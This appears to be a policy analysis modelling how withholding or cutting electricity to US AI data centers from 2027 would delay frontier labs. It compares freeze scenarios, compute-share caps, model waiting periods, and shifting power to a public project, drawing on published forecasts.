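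Gains in coding and monitoring don't produce equally large gains in algorithms. OpenAI notes that the least automated steps take up a larger share of researchers' time as the others get faster, and that a shortage of computing power may limit progress more as other obstacles disappear. A freeze on electricity supply would bring on this shortage sooner. Ten times as many ideas would help a lab only a little if it had just enough electricity to test the same number as before.

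Agents also use power. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's top researchers now run up agent bills of as much as $23,000 a day each. Thomas's estimate of revenue per gigawatt implies that a data center earns roughly $30,000 a day per megawatt, so a bill of that size corresponds to very roughly 0.8 MW. A hundred researchers with bills that size would need about 80 MW, more than the 45 MW that a 100-day training run of 10²⁶ operations would take on Grok 3's hardware. OpenAI said in July that coding agents' share of its research computing had grown a hundredfold in six months.

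A lab whose power supply was frozen could gain by moving half the power from its largest training run to AI agents that work on algorithms. If the agents raised algorithmic progress from threefold to sixfold a year, the lab would break even within a year and come out ahead every year after that.

Early tests suggest agents run out of easy improvements quickly. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had agents try to speed up the training of a small language model. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress leveled off after a few thousand dollars of computing. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at about $2,500 for each 1 percent gain in speed. A lab with newer agents might do better, but it couldn't count on twice the progress from twice the power.

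#### Could AI research outrun a freeze?

The worst case for a state would be AI research that sped itself up without more computing capacity. Each better model would find algorithms for the next one faster, so capability would accelerate on the power the lab already had. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this would happen if each additional ECI point made research at least 15 percent more productive.

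They estimate the actual figure at 9 percent or less. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers said AI had made them about four times as productive, and spreading that gain over 16 ECI points gives 9 percent per point. They think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only 2 to 4 percent per point.

The threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms are improving. Cunningham and colleagues used the older threefold rate. With Ho's tenfold rate and the same growth in research effort, the threshold falls to about 7 percent. Labs would be above that level based on the Anthropic survey, but still below it based on the METR survey. Ho thinks a shortage of computing would probably prevent a runaway acceleration, though he doesn't rule one out.

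Below the threshold, a power freeze slows a lab more the longer it lasts, because each new improvement is harder to find and the computing power available to find it hardly grows. Above the threshold, the lab would speed up despite the freeze. The state would then have to cut the power that the agents run on, which a limit on the largest training run wouldn't do.

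## How large and how long a denial would set private labs back by a year?

A state that refused all new power to private AI data centers in the United States from the start of 2027 would set the labs back by a year in about 20 months. By then it would be withholding roughly 29 GW, or 3.5 percent of US peak demand. If it also disconnected half of the existing data centers, the same setback would take just over 12 months. No denial could do it in less than a year, because even stopping a lab's progress completely delays it only by as long as the stoppage lasts.

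### From pace to delay

A lab that works at a fraction of its normal pace loses the rest of the time:

setback = (1 − pace) × length of the denial

Under a power freeze, labs keep 57 percent of their normal pace if algorithms improve without more computing, and 23 percent if algorithmic progress depends on it entirely. To set labs back by a year, the freeze would therefore have to last about 2.3 years (1 ÷ 0.43) in the first case and about 1.3 years (1 ÷ 0.77) in the second. If half of algorithmic progress depends on more computing, labs keep 40 percent of their normal pace and the freeze would have to last about 1.7 years.

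The closer labs were to a milestone when the denial began, the less the denial delays it. At 40 percent of the normal pace, a capability that labs would have reached in eight months takes 20 months and arrives a year late. One that was two years away takes five years and arrives three years late.

### The inputs

The model uses the middle of most of the ranges found so far.

| Input | Value | Measured or assumed |
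|---|---|---|
| US private AI power, start of 2027 | 28 GW | estimated from chip sales and known sites |
| The same at the start of 2030, with no denial | 100 GW | assumed, from a forecast |
| One leading lab's fleet, start of 2027 | 5 GW | forecast, between Anthropic's and OpenAI's |
| Its largest run, start of 2027 | 0.73 GW | projected from Grok 3 at the historical growth rate |
| Normal growth in training compute | 4.2 times a year | measured since 2018, assumed to continue |
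| Hardware efficiency | 1.4 times a year | measured, but the model assumes labs install new chips every year |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3 times a year | estimated, and possibly too low |
| Part of algorithmic progress that needs more computing | half | assumed |
| Replacement supply for all US labs | 5 GW in 2027, 9 GW in 2028, 16 GW in 2029 | forecast from equipment orders, plus 1.5 GW a year abroad |
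| US summer peak | 826 GW | grid planners' forecast for 2026 |

The 28 GW covers every AI data center in the country, since labs could rent any that the state left out. The replacement figures assume that on-site power doubles every year, the minimum growth SemiAnalysis expects. The model also assumes that labs spread any loss evenly over training, experiments and customers.

With these inputs, two rules cover most cases. Labs whose power stays constant make 40 percent of their normal progress. Each halving of their power also sets them back a further four and a half months, as a one-time loss. A little over three of those months come from the lost training compute, since log 2 ÷ log 12.6 is 0.27 years. The rest comes from algorithms that are less useful in smaller runs.

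### Four cases in the United States

In every case the denial starts in January 2027. Power withheld is the power US data centers would have had without the denial, minus the power they actually have.

| Case | Existing power cut | Time to a one-year setback | Power withheld by then | Share of US peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new grid power | none | about 2 years | 27 GW | 3.3% |
| No new power from any source | none | 20 months | 29 GW | 3.5% |
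| Half of fleet power removed, nothing new | 14 GW | just over 12 months | 30 GW | 3.6% |
| 95 percent removed, nothing new | 27 GW | 12 months | 41 GW | 5.0% |

The first three cases involve almost the same number of gigawatts. The third is faster because the labs lose 14 GW on the first day instead of missing out on growth month by month.

If the state kept each denial in place until the start of 2030, both the setback and the power withheld would keep growing.

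| Case | Setback by the start of 2030 | Power withheld | Share of US peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new grid power | 1.4 years | 47 GW | 5.7% |
| No new power from any source | 1.8 years | 72 GW | 8.7% |
| Half removed | 2.2 years | 86 GW | 10.4% |
| 95 percent removed | 3 years | 99 GW | 12.0% |

#### No new grid power

On-site plants and sites abroad would raise the labs' power from 28 GW to 33 GW in the first year, 42 GW in the second and 58 GW in the third. Progress would slow to about half its normal pace. This is a stall only in the weakest sense, because training runs would keep growing and each year's best model would still be clearly better than the last.

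The setback also grows more slowly over time. Labs lose about six months in the first year but only five in the third, because by then they are adding on-site power much faster.

#### No new power from any source

To hold labs at 28 GW, the state would also have to stop them from building their own power plants on site, and other countries would have to deny them capacity. The on-site plants matter more. If labs could still add 1.5 GW a year abroad, setting them back by a year would take only about a month longer.

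Progress slows further here, but better chips and algorithms keep both training runs and capability growing.

#### Half of fleet power removed

A lab with 5 GW would still have 2.5 GW, more than three times what its largest run needs, so it could finish any run in progress on time, and the loss of power would set back later models.

Capability would stop rising for about 11 months. The lab would keep its best model, but it couldn't train a better one until improvements in chips and algorithms had made up for the lost power. Training compute would take about two years to return to its old level. To extend the stall, the state would have to cut power roughly in half again every year.

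If labs obtained the replacement supply in the table of inputs, the denial would have to last about a year and a half, instead of just over a year, to set them back by a year. Labs could also turn away customers to free computing for research and training. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes an illustrative lab that spends 64 percent of its computing on making models more capable and 19 percent on serving customers. If that lab lost half its power and used everything left for research and training, its research computing would fall by 22 percent instead of 50 percent, and the denial would have to last about 17 months to set it back by a year. The lab would have no revenue during that time.

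#### Nearly all fleet power removed

Only this case would stall labs for several years in the strictest sense. The 5 GW lab would have 250 MW, about a third of what its largest run needs, so a 100-day run would take more than nine months even if the lab stopped everything else. Under the model's rules, a lab would need about four years of better chips and algorithms to surpass its previous best AI model. Each year of denial would add a year to the setback.

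The four-year figure depends on the state blocking replacement power. If labs could install generators at their disconnected campuses and rent chips abroad at the expected rates, they would be training better models again after about 17 months. The four-year figure also extrapolates far beyond what has been observed, since nobody has seen a leading lab try to work with a twentieth of its computing, and some companies would probably close.

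### What changes the answer most

The effect of a freeze depends most on how much algorithmic progress relies on computing and how fast training compute would have grown without a denial. This table shows how many years the second case, no new power from any source, would have to last to set private labs back by one year.

| Normal growth in training compute | Algorithms need no extra computing | Half of progress needs it | All of it does |
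|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times a year | 2.1 years | 1.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 4.2 times a year | 2.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.3 years |
| 2.5 times a year | 3.5 years | 2.2 years | 1.6 years |

The bottom row matches the growth in computing from AI chip sales and may be the better guide after 2028. In that row, a freeze takes longer to set labs back by a year, and that year represents less lost progress because normal progress multiplies effective compute by 7.5 a year instead of 12.6.

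Under the deepest cut, progress stops, so neither input much changes how long it takes to set the labs back by a year. How long the standstill lasts then depends on how much replacement power the labs find.

### When the power comes back

A setback measured on the last day of a denial would shrink afterward, because most of it would consist of computing that labs couldn't do for lack of power. Chip companies would have kept improving their products in the meantime, so a lab that got its power back could install the latest chips and train at nearly the scale it would have reached otherwise. Algorithms that work best in large runs would also become useful again.

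If algorithmic progress follows research effort, labs under a freeze would advance at 37 percent of their normal pace, and the freeze would have to last 19 months to set them back by a year. About eight months of that setback would come from missing training compute and four from missing algorithms. A lab that regained all its power at once would still be about four months behind, because it couldn't recover the research it hadn't done, and it would need another hundred days or so to train a model.

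Labs keep their campuses and chips through a power cut, so they could be close to their old position within several months of being reconnected. A freeze takes longer to undo because labs have to build the data centers they put off. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a $3 billion data center takes one to two years and that a very large data center or power plant, at $10 billion to $30 billion, takes two to three.

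*How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, describes a related danger. If countries agreed to hold back and left a lot of computing unused for AI development, progress could become very fast once the agreement collapsed. The same would be true of a domestic power cut that left millions of chips idle. To gain a lasting lead, a government would have to use the time it gained before restoring power, or restore it slowly.

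### Published estimates of delay

#### When computing grows more slowly

The closest published work on a freeze is *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025). It measures capability by METR's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do software tasks that an AI agent completes 50% of the time. This horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

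Their model has two parts. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of algorithms. Algorithms improve at a rate that depends on the computing available for experiments and on how good the algorithms already are, since ideas may get harder to find:

rate of improvement in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is algorithmic quality, E is experimental computing, and β and λ are constants. If E grows steadily, A eventually grows at λ ÷ β times E's rate. If training and experimental computing grow together, both parts of progress are proportional to growth in computing, so halving that growth halves the growth of the time horizon. In this model, a freeze leaves 23 percent of the normal pace, the lowest figure used above.

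Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version in which both researchers and computing contribute to algorithms. With OpenAI's staff growing by a factor of 1.6 a year, halving compute growth slows progress by about 45 percent instead of 50. If compute stops growing entirely, their constants imply that progress continues at about 34 percent of its normal pace. A one-year setback would then take roughly a year and a half, close to the 20 months in the second case.

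They tested one part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which models of different sizes share the same algorithms. If the theory is right, the time horizon should rise by a constant percentage for each percentage increase in training compute. It roughly did, over about four orders of magnitude, but gains leveled off somewhat in the largest models. They don't consider the test decisive. It also provides little evidence about whether algorithmic progress needs compute, which matters more here.

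The forecast uses OpenAI's own projection of its computing budget, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI that can do a month-long task with 50 percent reliability then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. With 80 percent reliability, it arrives seven years later than the trend suggests. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen after growth slows. Allowing for diminishing returns to training compute increases the delay to one-week tasks at 50 percent reliability from two years to seven.

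These delays come from limits on a company's spending, without anyone denying it capacity. If the estimates are right, a state that started a freeze in 2028 would be slowing labs that had already begun to slow down, and the bottom row of the earlier table would apply.

The forecast assumes that AI research can't speed itself up without more computing power. If it could, these estimates and those in the four cases would all be too long.

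#### When labs keep their power but can't use it for research

Larsen and Dean, who also work at the AI Futures Project, propose that companies limit the share of their computing that goes to making models more capable, with independent auditors checking the records. In what they call a rough estimate, capping that share at 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a rapid acceleration in AI progress driven by AI doing AI research) by about a year.

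The four-case model gives a similar answer. Going from 64 to 15 percent cuts research computing by a factor of 4.3, which sets labs back about nine and a half months, with a range of seven to 12 months depending on how heavily algorithms depend on computing. The two calculations share some assumptions, so their agreement is only moderate support for the estimate.

Larsen and Dean's proposal would delay labs by nearly as much as withholding about 29 GW for 20 months, without withholding any electricity. Labs would keep their data centers and sell the freed computing capacity to customers. But the state would need auditors inside each company, whereas a utility can enforce a power limit from outside. The auditors would also have to decide which work counts as capabilities research, which Larsen and Dean admit is hard to define precisely.

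#### How much the starting forecast matters

Forecasters disagree about when the most important milestones would arrive without restrictions. The LessWrong post *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) gives February 2029 for AI that outperforms top experts at nearly all cognitive work. The AI Futures Project's median is July 2027. Most of the difference comes from different assumptions about how quickly AI systems will learn to judge whether a research result will matter in practice.

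At 40 percent of the normal pace from January 2027, the July 2027 milestone would arrive in the spring of 2028, a little under ten months late, and the February 2029 milestone would arrive about three years late. These figures are rough because the calculation assumes a steady pace, while both forecasts expect progress to accelerate. If the earlier date is right, even a complete freeze starting in January would probably come too late to gain a full year, so a state that needed a year would have to cut existing power.

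### Why one lab's pause gains so little

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model this delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, but thinks the true delay is slightly longer.

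The main reason is that Anthropic didn't stop its other research. It kept its chips and electricity, so it could use them for experiments, further training of existing models and AI agents while it delayed the pretraining run. It can then apply whatever it learned in those six weeks to the run. A lab that had lost the power for a run of the same size would have had to give up other work.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a single lab lost all its power for a year, the others would continue, so the frontier would fall back by a few months at most, and less if the lab wasn't in the lead. The lab's customers and some of its researchers would move to competitors, which could use the extra revenue to build more data centers.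 If the denial covered every lab, they would have no competitor in the country to move to.

Rules that apply to every new model delay progress more than a single pause does. Amodei has proposed that labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for their own AI research. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Lifland expects that continuing it would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively.

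Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate that a 60-day waiting period would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day period would delay it by 37. The delays are small because labs would keep doing research with their previous model, which is only slightly worse. The delays are longer than the waiting period because the wait applies to each new model.

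### Putting a public project ahead

A government that mainly wants to beat private labs may not need to stall them, because each gigawatt it moves from them to its own project reduces their computing capacity and adds to its own.

Suppose five labs have 5 GW each and the public project has 2.5 GW. If the government only withheld power, it would have to withhold 12.5 GW, half of the labs' total, to bring each lab down to the project's size. If it instead moved power evenly from the labs to the project, 2.1 GW would be enough, because all six would then have about 4.6 GW.

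| Project's power compared with each lab's | Power to transfer | Power to withhold without a transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2.1 GW | 12.5 GW |
| Twice as much | 5.4 GW | 18.8 GW |

The transfers would barely slow the labs. Moving 2.1 GW would set them back by about two and a half weeks, and moving 5.4 GW by about seven weeks.

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) makes a similar argument about countries. Parrack thinks the United States' real advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI computing, rather than its research lead of a few months. As AI systems take over more research, extra computing supplies more AI researchers and more experiments, so it increasingly speeds up research. A public project with twice a lab's computing could gain on that lab in the same way.

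He also considers the objection that China might pool its computing while American companies couldn't. Private labs could also pool theirs to compete with a public project. After the 2.1 GW transfer, the five labs together would still have almost 23 GW, five times as much as the project would have. The government would have to either keep the labs from merging or renting computing to each other, or transfer much more power.

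More electricity alone wouldn't put the project ahead. It would also need chips to use the power, and if it began with worse algorithms and fewer researchers, it might stay behind for some time. In the model, doubling the project's computing is worth four and a half months, which wouldn't be enough to close a one-year gap with the leading lab. Combining a transfer with a freeze could close it, because the project would gain about seven months a year on the labs if it kept up the normal pace while they worked at 40 percent of it.

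#### How large could the project be?

Berg and Ho estimated in July 2025 that a national project with computing equivalent to 27 million H100 chips could complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 used. Pooling existing computing under one organization, with no extra spending, would give it four or five times as much as the largest project had. They consider this increase worth about a year of growth in training compute.

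To get 7.4 GW for the whole cluster, they assume that an eight-chip H100 server draws 10.2 kilowatts, cooling and other needs add 10 percent, and utilization is 40 percent. They also assume that hardware becomes 40 percent more efficient each year and that every chip matches that trend for the year it ships.

That now looks too optimistic, because it implies about 4,000 H100 equivalents per megawatt of IT power, nearly twice the 2,200 expected at Meta's Hyperion site in January 2028. At Hyperion's ratio, 27 million H100 equivalents would need about 12.3 GW of IT power, or 13.5 GW with the same allowance for cooling.

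The project would disrupt private labs much more at the higher figure. If the government supplied 7.4 GW by taking over existing AI sites, it would use about a quarter of the 28 GW at such sites in the United States. At 13.5 GW, it would use almost half. Private labs would then be in nearly the same position as in the third case, with no better models for most of a year, even if the government did not intend to stall them.

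Foreign labs would keep working during the denial. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American development halted. It puts the current American lead at four to eight months, but expects Chinese labs to slow down without American models and algorithms to copy. A government that cut its own labs' power this deeply would therefore have about a year to get its project to the frontier before a foreign lab reached it.
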